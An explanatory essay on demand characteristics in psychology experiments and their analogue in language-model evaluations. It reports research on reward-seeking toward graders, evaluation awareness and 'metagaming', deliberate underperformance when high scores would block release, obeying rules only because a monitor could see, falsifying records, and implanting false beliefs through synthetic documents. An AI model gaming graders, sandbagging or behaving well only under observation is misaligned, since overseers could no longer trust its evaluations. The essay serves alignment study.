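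An engaged follower wants the research to succeed, and follows the experimenter as long as he seems to be serving it. She isn't obeying in Wolff's sense, since she doesn't act merely because someone told her to. She isn't necessarily trying to please the designer either.

Haslam and colleagues ran their study online with 100 volunteers, 25 for each prod. They told the volunteers it was about how the brain links words and images. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups, which became steadily more pleasant, from the Ku Klux Klan to a family walking in a park. For each, they had to choose from five insulting words, such as "lazy" or "cruel". After every choice, they read their prod and clicked a button to continue or stop.

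| Prod | Average point reached, out of 30 | Finished all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 21.7 | 24% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 26.9 | 64% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 23.0 | 56% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 19.5 | 44% |

People who read that the experiment required them to continue went significantly further than those who read the polite request or the claim that they had no choice. Each person read only one prod from the start, so fatigue with earlier prods can't explain the difference. Haslam and colleagues concluded that people "do not naturally obey orders" and that a cause they identify with motivates them to continue.

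The results support the part about the experiment's needs better than the part about orders. More people finished after reading that they had no choice (44%) than after reading "Please continue" (24%). The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that orders put people off more than requests do. The supposed order also appeared above a button marked "Click to Stop", so people may have reacted to an obvious falsehood rather than to being given an order.

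Four prods are also too few to show which quality of a prod matters. A separate group of 25 people had classified them, and they saw the same prods as referring to science and as giving a justification (the two measures correlated perfectly). Perhaps any reason would have worked as well as a scientific one.

Participants reported strong support for psychological science afterwards, averaging 5.4 on a 1-to-7 scale, but much less identification with the researchers, at 3.0. Only 68 of the 100 answered these questions, though, and people who dislike psychology were probably more likely to have left. All the participants had also signed up to help with psychological research without pay, which makes engaged followers easier to find among them.

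The task was far milder than Milgram's, as Haslam and colleagues acknowledge. It had no learner asking to be let out and no experimenter in the room. Milgram had already found that participants obeyed much less when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, so a sentence on a screen may be a poor test of how people respond to orders given in person.

Interviews from Milgram's laboratory give little support to engaged followership. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied conversations recorded straight after the sessions and found little sign that people had continued for the sake of science. They found much more scepticism that anyone had been harmed. Participants might have shared the study's aims without thinking to mention them. Either explanation could also have been an excuse, but "I did it for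 science" is as good an excuse as "I knew he was all right", and people gave it much less often.

### What the studies rule out

None of these studies isolates a single motive, but each one makes a particular claim harder to defend.

| Evidence | Claim it undermines | What could still explain the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Orne and Evans's snake and acid tasks | anyone who follows a dangerous-looking order must be willing to cause harm | trust, obedience or a wish to please |
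| Holland's three groups | obedience and visible distress show that people were deceived | trust, or obedience regardless of harm |
| Milgram's questionnaire | everyone who obeyed had seen through the deception | obedience, or a wish to help |
| Perry and colleagues' comparison | belief in the shocks was unrelated to obedience | doubt that led to obedience, or excuses made afterwards |
| Sheridan and King's puppy | people continue only when they think the shocks are fake | obedience, a wish to help, or trust that the harm had limits |
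| Haslam and colleagues' separate prods | the most order-like wording works best | shared aims, or a need for any reason at all |

Burger and colleagues' figures don't belong in the table, because the fixed sequence could have produced them by itself.

Obedience and engaged followership would lead to different behavior if the experimenter gave an order that plainly damaged the study. In the picture task, he might tell people to choose the same word for every remaining photograph so that he could go home early. Someone who defers to him would do it, while someone who cares about the science would object. The order would hurt no one, so trust in the university's precautions wouldn't affect the choice. But a participant might well decide that such a peculiar order was the real test, and then her choice would depend on her guess about what the study's designer wanted.

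## What happens when a language model is told about conflicting authorities in its prompt?

A researcher can confront a language model with two authorities without using actors. She can write a prompt, the text the model receives, that states what each authority says or wants, and run it thousands of times with the authorities swapped. The model may still infer what the prompt's writer is after, as Orne's participants did with the experimenter.

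### The same wrong answer from a source or a user

The simplest test varies who endorses a claim. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions, each with a wrong answer. In one condition, a note began "According to the verified source, the answer is". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the same answer.

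Kumar and Chopra took the questions that each model got right without any endorsement and counted how often the source's note made it switch to the wrong answer. Seven of the eight models switched on between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of these questions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro switched on only 0.6%.

The user usually had less influence than the source. For Grok-4.20, the source's endorsement raised the share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points and the user's by 0.8. For GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the figures were 79.3 and 20.8. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

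"Verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure", so some of the difference between the source's influence and the user's may come from the wording. Kumar and Chopra found that hedged notes from a source persuaded models least and "verified" ones most. In a later version, they kept the quoted claim identical and changed only whether the speaker was described as "a verified expert source" or "the user". A gap of 20 to 50 points remained in the three models they tested. This version still describes the source as more expert than the user, so it doesn't show that models prefer documents to people.

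### Removing the source from the model's activations

Kumar and Chopra also looked at whether models process the two endorsements in the same way. A model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts in which the source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement. The difference, called a direction, shows how the activations shift when the source endorses a wrong answer. They found a direction for the user's endorsement in the same way.

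They then removed one direction at a time while the model was answering. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the model continues with:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If a model's activations were just two numbers, (3, 4), removing the direction (1, 0) would leave (0, 4). This erases any information stored along that direction and keeps the rest. The table shows, in percentage points, how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers.

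| Model | Direction removed | When the source endorsed the wrong answer | When the user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing each direction had a larger effect on the endorsement that direction came from than on the other. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction made the model agree with the user slightly more often, so the procedure wasn't simply making the model more accurate. The separation is uneven in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

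As a control, Kumar and Chopra removed a direction linked to the model's usual manner as an assistant. This changed the results for the three models in the table by less than 3 points. But in OLMo-2 it reduced agreement with the source by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction did (65.9), so they drew no causal conclusion about that model. Gemma-4 often followed the source's wrong answers, but changing its activations along the fitted direction had no reliable effect.

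The source and user directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, and that a small remainder represents who gave it. They tested this remainder by shifting the activations for a source's claim towards those for a user's, without changing any text. For the three models in the table, the shift removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers.

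These experiments measure whether a model accepts a claim. A "verified source" for a trivia answer has no wishes to satisfy, so a model treats the source as a theoretical authority when it believes the answer, much as Deutsch and Gerard's reader trusts a measuring instrument. Kumar and Chopra note that a model could refuse a document's instructions and still believe its false account of the facts. A model might also repeat the endorsed answer because it supposes the prompt's writer wants to see it, and no condition in the study varied what the writer seemed to want.

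### Naming the experiment

Unlike most of Orne's participants, models have probably read about the experiment. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model may answer test questions by recognising them from its training text, in which case the answers reveal little about the trait the researcher wants to measure.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much it matters whether the prompt names the experiment. Half the trials named it, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, and the other half presented the same task as a routine exercise. Bose also ran each task in its textbook form and in a version with invented content, such as strings of symbols instead of lines.

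The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, the larger sibling of GPT-OSS-20B. All but one row use the textbook version.

| Effect | Experiment not named | Experiment named | Typical human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: repeating the majority's wrong answer | 0% | 83.3% | about 37% |
| Framing: choosing a sure outcome more often when the prompt describes it as a gain than as a loss | 2 points | 62 points | about 50 points |
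| Anchoring on known facts: moving an estimate towards an arbitrary number (0 = ignores it, 1 = adopts it) | 0 | 0 | about 0.49 |
| Anchoring on invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost: continuing a poor project because of past spending | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

The model showed conformity and framing effects only when the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring depended on whether the model knew the answer. When the quantity was invented, the arbitrary number was the only information available, so using it may have been sensible. Another experiment, on favouring one's own group, was hard to interpret because the model often refused to divide points between groups.

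The model conformed more in the named version of Asch's task than people did in Asch's study. Without the name, it showed no sign of deferring to the majority. When it did conform, it sometimes wrote down the correct answer and then changed it to match the group's, so in those cases it hadn't simply misjudged the lines.

Bose considers several explanations. The model may recognise the experiment and do what it thinks a participant is supposed to do, which would be a guess about what the designer wants. The word "conformity" may also work as an instruction, which the model could follow without guessing what the designer hopes to find. Or the model may be repeating memorised results.

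Conformity fell from 83.3% to 39.2% when symbols replaced the lines, so memory of the particular experiment probably plays some part in it. The framing effect instead grew from 62 to 79 points with an invented scenario, which is hard to explain by memory of one textbook result. The model might still have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments respond differently to gains and losses. Bose used only one scenario for each version, so the increase could also come from something peculiar to the new one.

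Giving the model Asch's task but calling it a study of anchoring would help to separate these explanations. If the model conforms only because the prompt mentions conformity, it should stop conforming. If it recognises the task by its structure once it knows it is in a psychology experiment, it might conform anyway. Bose proposed this test but had not run it.

Bose also gave the conformity task to two of Meta's Llama models, and both conformed less than 1% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment. The larger one reached 46.2% when the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly", but only 3.8% when symbols replaced the lines. That description is close to an instruction to agree. Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, so the full pattern in the table may be specific to that model.

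The name reveals to the subject what the study is about, as the sentences in de Quidt and colleagues' demand treatments do. The model may also respond to it by playing a human participant, which would make the model more like one of Orne's simulators.

### Telling a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues tested conflicting wishes more directly, in an experiment much like the imaginary one with cards and trays. They gave models short programming tasks, such as writing a function that picks out names beginning with A. The prompt also said that one authority rewarded a particular coding style and that another preferred the opposite. The authorities were the grader, the users of language models and OpenAI's leadership.

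One style choice was between double and single quotation marks, which doesn't affect whether the program works. The researchers also swapped the two authorities' preferences to cancel out any habit of using one style. The contrastive gap is how often a model used a style when the grader wanted it, minus how often it used that style when the other authority wanted it and the grader wanted the opposite.

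They first checked that the method could find a preference they had planted. When they told a model to satisfy one authority "at all costs", the gap favored that authority, often by more than 90 percentage points. They then dropped this instruction and tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken early and late in a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. They also tested gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model. Of the three, only gpt-5.5 had received safety training. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, when the statement about the authorities was in the user's message.

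| Model | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | +56 | +50 |
| o3, late checkpoint | +69 | +48 |
| gpt-5.5 | +17 | +5 |

Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader in every condition. Højmark and colleagues therefore accept the method for detecting reward-seeking, but not for measuring it, because it can't reliably show which of two models is more reward-seeking.

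Part of the trouble is that the gaps depend on where the statement appears. OpenAI's models can receive instructions from the system, the developer and the user, and are trained to give these different priority. When the statement was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had larger gaps than the late one. When it was in the user's message, the late checkpoint had the larger gap against users, and the two checkpoints' gaps against leadership were about equal. gpt-5.5 responded more when the statement came from the developer than when it came from the user.

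The researchers also added a short line before some tasks, labelling them "subtle_bug", to make models think about whether they were being tested. When the user's message described the authorities, gpt-5.5's gaps were +40 against users and +19 against leadership without the line, and −5 and −9 with it. Adding one line with no mention of any authority therefore changed the model from looking like a reward-seeker to looking like slightly the opposite. Lin cites a similar case in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had found in GPT models.

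Højmark and colleagues ran five more tests in which the model could find or read about a grader's preferences, but these didn't settle which o3 checkpoint was more reward-seeking. In one, the user asked for an even number, but according to the prompt, the grader rewarded odd ones. The early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking in two of the five tests, the late one in two others, and they tied in the remaining one. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, so it may have attended less to everything in the prompt, including the grader's preferences.

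Højmark and colleagues also distrust these rankings because they expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning, as they found with contrastive SDF. This reason is less convincing on its own, because someone who doubts the SDF results could take the disagreement as evidence against them instead. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the models' written reasoning fits both views. But the prompt method's sensitivity to placement and to a one-line label is a problem whichever checkpoint is more reward-seeking.

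### When the model thinks the conflict is a test

These models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before answering. Højmark and colleagues found that the models often ignored the statement about the authorities and just wrote the program, so they added a hint that began, "Please explicitly reason about the preferences of the given authorities." The hint made the models consider the conflict, but it also revealed what the experiment was about, which makes it a strong demand characteristic in Orne's terms.

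One chain of thought from the late o3 checkpoint shows the hint affecting the model's reasoning. The model first reasoned that it needed double quotation marks to score well, because the grader preferred them. It then wrote that the conversation "emphasises to reason about authority preferences" and considered whether it should side with OpenAI's leadership even if that meant a lower grade. It used single quotation marks. The prompt also included the line meant to make models think about tests.

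Another model decided to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that. The prompt had said that the grader wanted something else, so the model apparently had a different grader in mind, the one who would score the test itself. The experiment counts this as siding with users, although the model was still trying to score well. A reward-seeking model could therefore look less reward-seeking simply because it was better at guessing who would actually score it.

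In another example, gpt-5.5 wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" Participants in Milgram's Experiment 15 may also have suspected a trap. Milgram could only ask them afterwards what they thought, whereas a chain of thought records some of a model's guesses before it acts. But the chain of thought may leave out considerations that affected the answer.

Højmark and colleagues picked these examples because they were unusually clear. The o3 checkpoints rarely wrote that they were in a test and then chose against the stated grader, though gpt-5.5 did so more often when the statement was in the user's message. The reasoning usually moved between several ideas about what the test might be, and no single idea explained the final choice.

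Højmark and colleagues think this kind of reasoning probably explains why the prompt method failed to rank the checkpoints. They may be right, but the evidence is incomplete. Rambling reasoning makes it hard to tell why a model chose a style, but the researchers calculate the gap from the programs, not the reasoning. If suspecting a test rarely leads models to defy the grader, those cases can't change the gap much. The explanation works only if models act on such suspicions more often than they write them down, or lose track of the grader's preference while they speculate.

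### Reasoning about who is checking

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. In tabletop games, a player is metagaming when she uses knowledge from outside the story to choose what her character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. This is broader than evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

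In one example, a late o3 checkpoint was instructed not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using it, reasoned that someone monitoring the conversation would see the code run, and decided to obey. That reasoning didn't depend on whether the model was in a test, in training or talking to a real user. Kelman would have called this compliance, which lasts only while someone can check.

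Metagaming became more common during o3's capability training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of responses showing awareness of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of this kind. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't just writing more about everything.

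The incentive in the prompt also affects how much a model writes about being tested. In another test, the prompt says that the model is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will stop OpenAI from releasing it, which creates an incentive to do badly on purpose. The model discussed the evaluation more and more during training. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the prompt so that scoring below the threshold would stop the release, they found no such increase. Both prompts say that this is an evaluation, so how much a model writes about being tested is a poor guide to the information it has.

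The model's guesses about the designer were often odd. Across five alignment tests, it mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with deception or evaluation. A model can therefore act on what it thinks the designer wants even when it is wrong about who the designer is.

Safety training didn't consistently remove metagaming. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible programming task. In the test where a high score blocks release, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether these last drops meant that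 the model had come to act honestly for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the published examples from the transcripts show metagaming at all.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of the company's own conversations with Codex, its programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public use. These figures include only metagaming that the models put into words and that the first round of automated screening picked up.

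Models can also represent a grader internally without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on training episodes in which neither the prompt nor Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned grading. A monitor that reads the model's activations still found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of these episodes. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores, which is better evidence that the representation affects behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning made models' behaviour depend more on whether anyone was overseeing them.

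Teaching a model the authorities' preferences through synthetic documents removes the suspicious statement from the prompt, but the model can still suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues used other models to search about 80,000 responses from models taught this way, then checked the most suspicious by hand. In one response, a model wondered whether the grader's supposed preference was a red herring. In another, an o3 checkpoint guessed that it was being tested on whether it would put coding style ahead of a promise. The guess was wrong, but the model treated the preference as real and decided that the style mattered more.

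## Why is it not enough to teach a model what one authority wants?

The simplest way to use synthetic documents would be to teach a model that the grader likes a certain coding style and see whether the model adopts it. Højmark and colleagues tried a version of this before they settled on pairs of authorities. It failed because their models changed style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents were about. To see why, it helps to know how researchers write the documents and how firmly models come to believe them.

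### Inventing a world

Researchers begin SDF by writing a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the chosen claim is true, including background and reasons. In one of Højmark and colleagues' fictional worlds, the European Union has passed a "Digital Code Clarity Act" that requires programmers to build lists with for-loops instead of list comprehensions. Both are common in Python, and both work. A for-loop starts with an empty list and adds the items one at a time, while a list comprehension produces the whole list in a single expression.

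Next, a language model picks out the separate facts in the description and writes many kinds of documents around them. Højmark and colleagues' collection includes a screencast script, a company style guide and a staff meeting transcript in which a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as announcing that double quotation marks "aren't just a style choice". The researchers then train the model they want to study on these documents, using the same method as in pretraining.

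Højmark and colleagues wrote 24 worlds, one for each combination of four authorities, three style choices and two opposite preferences. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code. Each world had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads).

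A few facts can produce a very large collection of documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with 11 facts, then lists 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. A model then writes one to ten documents for each idea.

Variety in the training documents is useful. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared collections of 40,000 texts, ranging from paraphrases of a single description to documents written from many different prompts. Training on paraphrases was enough to make a model give the false answer when asked directly, but training on more varied documents made it much more likely to use the false claim in tasks that only touched on it.

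Højmark and colleagues checked every world by hand to make sure the documents described what an authority wanted but didn't show AI models acting on it. If the documents had shown models writing for-loops, a model trained on them might have imitated those models, whatever it thought anyone wanted.

### How firmly do models believe the documents?

Stating what an authority wants in the prompt would be much less work than teaching it to the model, but the model might take the statement for a test. Højmark and colleagues also expected models to disbelieve such statements. Many of the claims they used are odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops, and a model that reads one in its prompt can compare it with everything it already knows.

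Slocum and colleagues compared the two methods by giving 24 false beliefs, one at a time, to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B through either SDF or the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. They also tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes particular associations inside a model, but it did poorly throughout.

One of the false beliefs was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model would use this belief, the researchers gave it jobs such as programming a smart oven. They also asked it to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. In tests like these, either SDF or a prompt was usually enough to make the model act on a false claim, except for the most absurd ones.

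Prompting and SDF produced different answers when Slocum and colleagues challenged the model. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, but the researchers taught the model that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model answered that it had passed and gave the invented margin.

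Most SDF beliefs also survived four rounds of argument with a second model. Longer reasoning made little difference either. When the work was repeated with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which researchers train a model on synthetic documents with the relevant fact stated in its prompt. This produces stronger belief than prompting an ordinary model, but if someone keeps arguing, the model abandons the belief more easily than it would after ordinary SDF.

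A model that sticks to a claim may only be pretending to believe it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it can be hard to tell whether a prompt has changed what a model believes or only what it will say, and that fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that SDF models are not just pretending. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would do real harm. When the claim was false but not absurd, the pretending model was much more likely than the SDF model to drop it.

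They also looked for signs of belief in the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones. After either SDF or a prompt, a probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They taught a smaller Llama model 20 true claims and 20 false ones, and trained probes specifically to separate true claims from false ones, including the newly taught claims. The table shows the probes' results on claims left out of their training.

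| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | no |
| An earlier event | the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | in two of five cases |
| A technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | yes |
| A contradiction of basic knowledge | gravity weakens with the cube of distance | yes |

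Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. The synthetic documents contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this.

The clearest failures involved claims like the one about gravity. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it found the mistake. Beliefs of every kind also weakened when the model seemed to have run a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth. However, a search result supporting the false claim misled an ordinary model about as easily, so the weakening mostly shows how much models rely on search results.

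SDF probably works well for teaching a model that an authority prefers for-loops, because that claim doesn't contradict any law of nature. But the model must also think of the preference when it writes code. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that their models could often say what an authority wanted when asked, but failed to use this knowledge in a task.

Slocum and colleagues found that a model can bring up an implanted claim too readily. They taught a model that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had won unanimous approval, and it mentioned the drug when someone asked how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases in general. They reduced such mentions by mixing in ordinary web text and putting a marker at the start of each document, so that the model learned to bring up the claim mainly after the marker. Højmark and colleagues left out both measures so that their models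 would recall the preferences more readily. The drawback is that a model becomes slightly better at identifying which of its beliefs were implanted. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a LessWrong post by Apollo Research, covers several changes to the standard recipe. Even with the changes, Højmark and colleagues' models seldom recalled the preferences in some tasks.

### Does it matter who vouches for a claim?

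Kumar and Chopra found with their "verified source" that the source of a false claim in a prompt can make a large difference. Earlier work had suggested that models learn more from training documents that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the source makes a large difference there too.

One experiment used a model to rewrite its documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody. These changes made no real difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

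Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was false, and in one version that it came from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened only the most absurd beliefs. When asked, the model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its beliefs. To prevent this, the researchers had to train the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true.

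Which authority wants something may still affect what a model does. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, a scientist or an institute vouches for a claim about concrete or cakes, whereas in Højmark and colleagues' documents, the claim itself is that somebody has a preference. A model might believe that the grader likes comprehensions just as firmly after reading a blog post as after reading an academic paper, and its behavior might still depend heavily on the preference being the grader's.

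The finding makes one objection to Højmark and colleagues' method less worrying. A model probably won't believe the documents about OpenAI's leadership more firmly than those about users just because they sound more official.

### How one authority's wish becomes another's

Slocum and colleagues focused on isolated beliefs, but note that many applications in AI safety may require implanting larger systems of connected beliefs. What one authority wants is connected to what other authorities want. Participants in Orne's adding task took the assistant's instruction as a clue to what the experimenter wanted, and a model can likewise take a grader's wishes as a clue to what the company that built the model wants.

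Højmark and colleagues discovered this while testing their method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known disposition. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Then they taught these models in some cases that one authority preferred comprehensions, and in others that it preferred for-loops, and measured how much the difference changed the code.

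The model trained to please leadership should have changed its style a lot after reading about leadership's preference and very little after reading about anyone else's. But Højmark and colleagues found that the shift was roughly the same regardless of whose preference the model read about, so they couldn't use the test to identify which authority they had trained each model to please.

The models' written reasoning suggested that they inferred what one authority wants from what they had learned about another, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. In one experiment, a leadership-pleasing model learned from synthetic documents that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. When it later wrote a program, it first considered what leadership would expect. It reasoned that "OpenAI leadership cares deeply about meeting the requirements of EU digital law" and concluded that it had to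 use comprehensions.

The inference is sensible, because a company that sells software in Europe has good reason to want its code to comply with European law. EU law was therefore a poor control for these models, since even one that cared only about leadership had a reason to follow it. Likewise, a developer normally builds a grader to reward the behavior it wants, so a model loyal to the developer should treat the grader's preferences as good evidence of the developer's.

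Højmark and colleagues also suggest a less rational explanation: SDF makes the new preference so prominent that it may spread to the model's ideas about other authorities without any inference. The three reasoning excerpts they print look like inference, but they all come from one kind of model, and a model could have picked the style first and justified it afterwards. Teaching the model about the coding tastes of a group whose views OpenAI has no reason to share, such as a local chess club, could help separate the explanations. If the model still attributed those tastes to leadership, the preference would probably be spreading without inference.

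A third possibility is that some of the shift came from the model concluding that comprehensions make better programs, not from trying to please anybody. The screencast script claims that graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise and that programs with comprehensions pass 96% of quality checks, so a model could reasonably draw that conclusion. It would then be treating the grader as a theoretical authority, like a patient who accepts a diagnosis, and would not need to guess what the developer thinks.

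### Two models with the same result

A small invented model, which doesn't come from Højmark and colleagues, shows how belief transfer hides the difference between a model that pleases the grader and one that pleases the developer. Suppose that each of the two wants either comprehensions, written as +1, or for-loops, written as −1. Let w_G be the weight that a language model gives to what the grader wants, and w_D the weight that it gives to what the developer wants. If it believes that the grader wants *g* and the developer wants *d*, then:

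log-odds of using comprehensions = *b* + w_G·*g* + w_D·*d*

Here *b* stands for the model's existing habit. Log-odds are another way to write a probability, where 0 means 50%, +1 means about 73%, and −1 means about 27%.

The documents tell the model what the grader wants, but leave it to guess what the developer wants. Let *t* be the share of the grader's preference that it attributes to the developer. If *t* is 1, the model assumes that the developer wants exactly what the grader wants, and if *t* is 0, it draws no conclusion about the developer. When researchers swap the grader's preference from −1 to +1, the model's guess about the developer moves from −*t* to +*t*. The log-odds therefore shift by:

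2(w_G + *t*·w_D)

The table applies the formula to five imaginary models with no existing habit (*b* = 0).

| Model | w_G | w_D | *t* | Shift in log-odds | Comprehensions when the grader wants for-loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases only the grader | 1 | 0 | any value | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Pleases only the developer, assumes full agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
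| Pleases only the developer, cares more, assumes less agreement | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Pleases both equally, assumes full agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Pleases only the developer, draws no conclusion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The first four models behave identically, although the first ignores the developer and the next two ignore the grader. Running more programming tasks would make the 27% and 73% more precise but wouldn't show which model produced them. Only the last model can be identified from its behavior, because it fails to make an inference that a loyal model would probably make.

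Repeating the experiment with documents about the developer does not always solve this. If the model transfers beliefs equally in both directions, the shift in the second run will be 2(w_D + *t*·w_G). When *t* is 0.5, the second run helps, because a model with w_G = 0 and w_D = 1 would shift by 1 after documents about the grader and by 2 after documents about the developer. But when *t* is 1, both formulas become 2(w_G + w_D), and the shift is the same whichever authority the researchers choose. Højmark and colleagues found this pattern.

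Partial transfer can also produce that pattern. Suppose a model gives leadership a weight of 5, gives EU law no weight of its own, and attributes 70% of EU law's preference to leadership. Swapping leadership's preference would raise its use of comprehensions from 0.7% to 99.3% (about 99 percentage points), and swapping EU law's preference would raise it from 2.9% to 97.1% (about 94 points). The shifts in log-odds are 10 and 7, but the two results look almost the same because the rates start near 0% and end near 100% in both cases. Højmark and colleagues write that their models' changes had "saturated", so this may have been part of the problem.

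Another idea is to measure *t* by asking the model what it thinks the developer wants. This is Orne's post-experimental inquiry, and it has similar weaknesses. The question may prompt an inference that the model wouldn't have made while programming. As in the gravity example, a model can also rely on a belief in one setting and reject it in another, so *t* may differ between an interview and a coding task.

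Researchers could instead pick something nobody would expect the developer to want, such as a grader that rewards programs for cheating on their tests. That would bring *t* close to or below zero. But cheating isn't neutral, so a model might refuse for its own reasons, just as many of Milgram's participants wanted to stop before anyone told them to.

When a choice is neutral, such as between comprehensions and for-loops, researchers can't leave the model to guess which one the developer prefers. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught their models that the two authorities had opposite preferences.

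## What do language models do after being taught that two authorities disagree?

In a method they call contrastive SDF, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the same model on synthetic documents about two authorities. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then write the same programs, with nothing in the prompt about what either authority likes, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

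A model that defers to leadership can no longer infer leadership's preferences from the grader's, an inference that spoiled the single-authority version.

### Building the two copies

The four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) make six pairs. The researchers test each pair on three style choices and train two copies of the model for each combination, so a full study of one model takes 36 rounds of training. One choice is between comprehensions and for-loops, and another is between double and single quotation marks. The third is between defensive programs, which catch an error with a "try-except" block and return something harmless, and offensive programs, which stop as soon as something goes wrong.

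Højmark and colleagues describe all three choices as neutral because none has a correct answer. That description fits the choice of quotation marks best. Defensive and offensive programs handle bad data differently, and that difference alone might lead a model to favor one.

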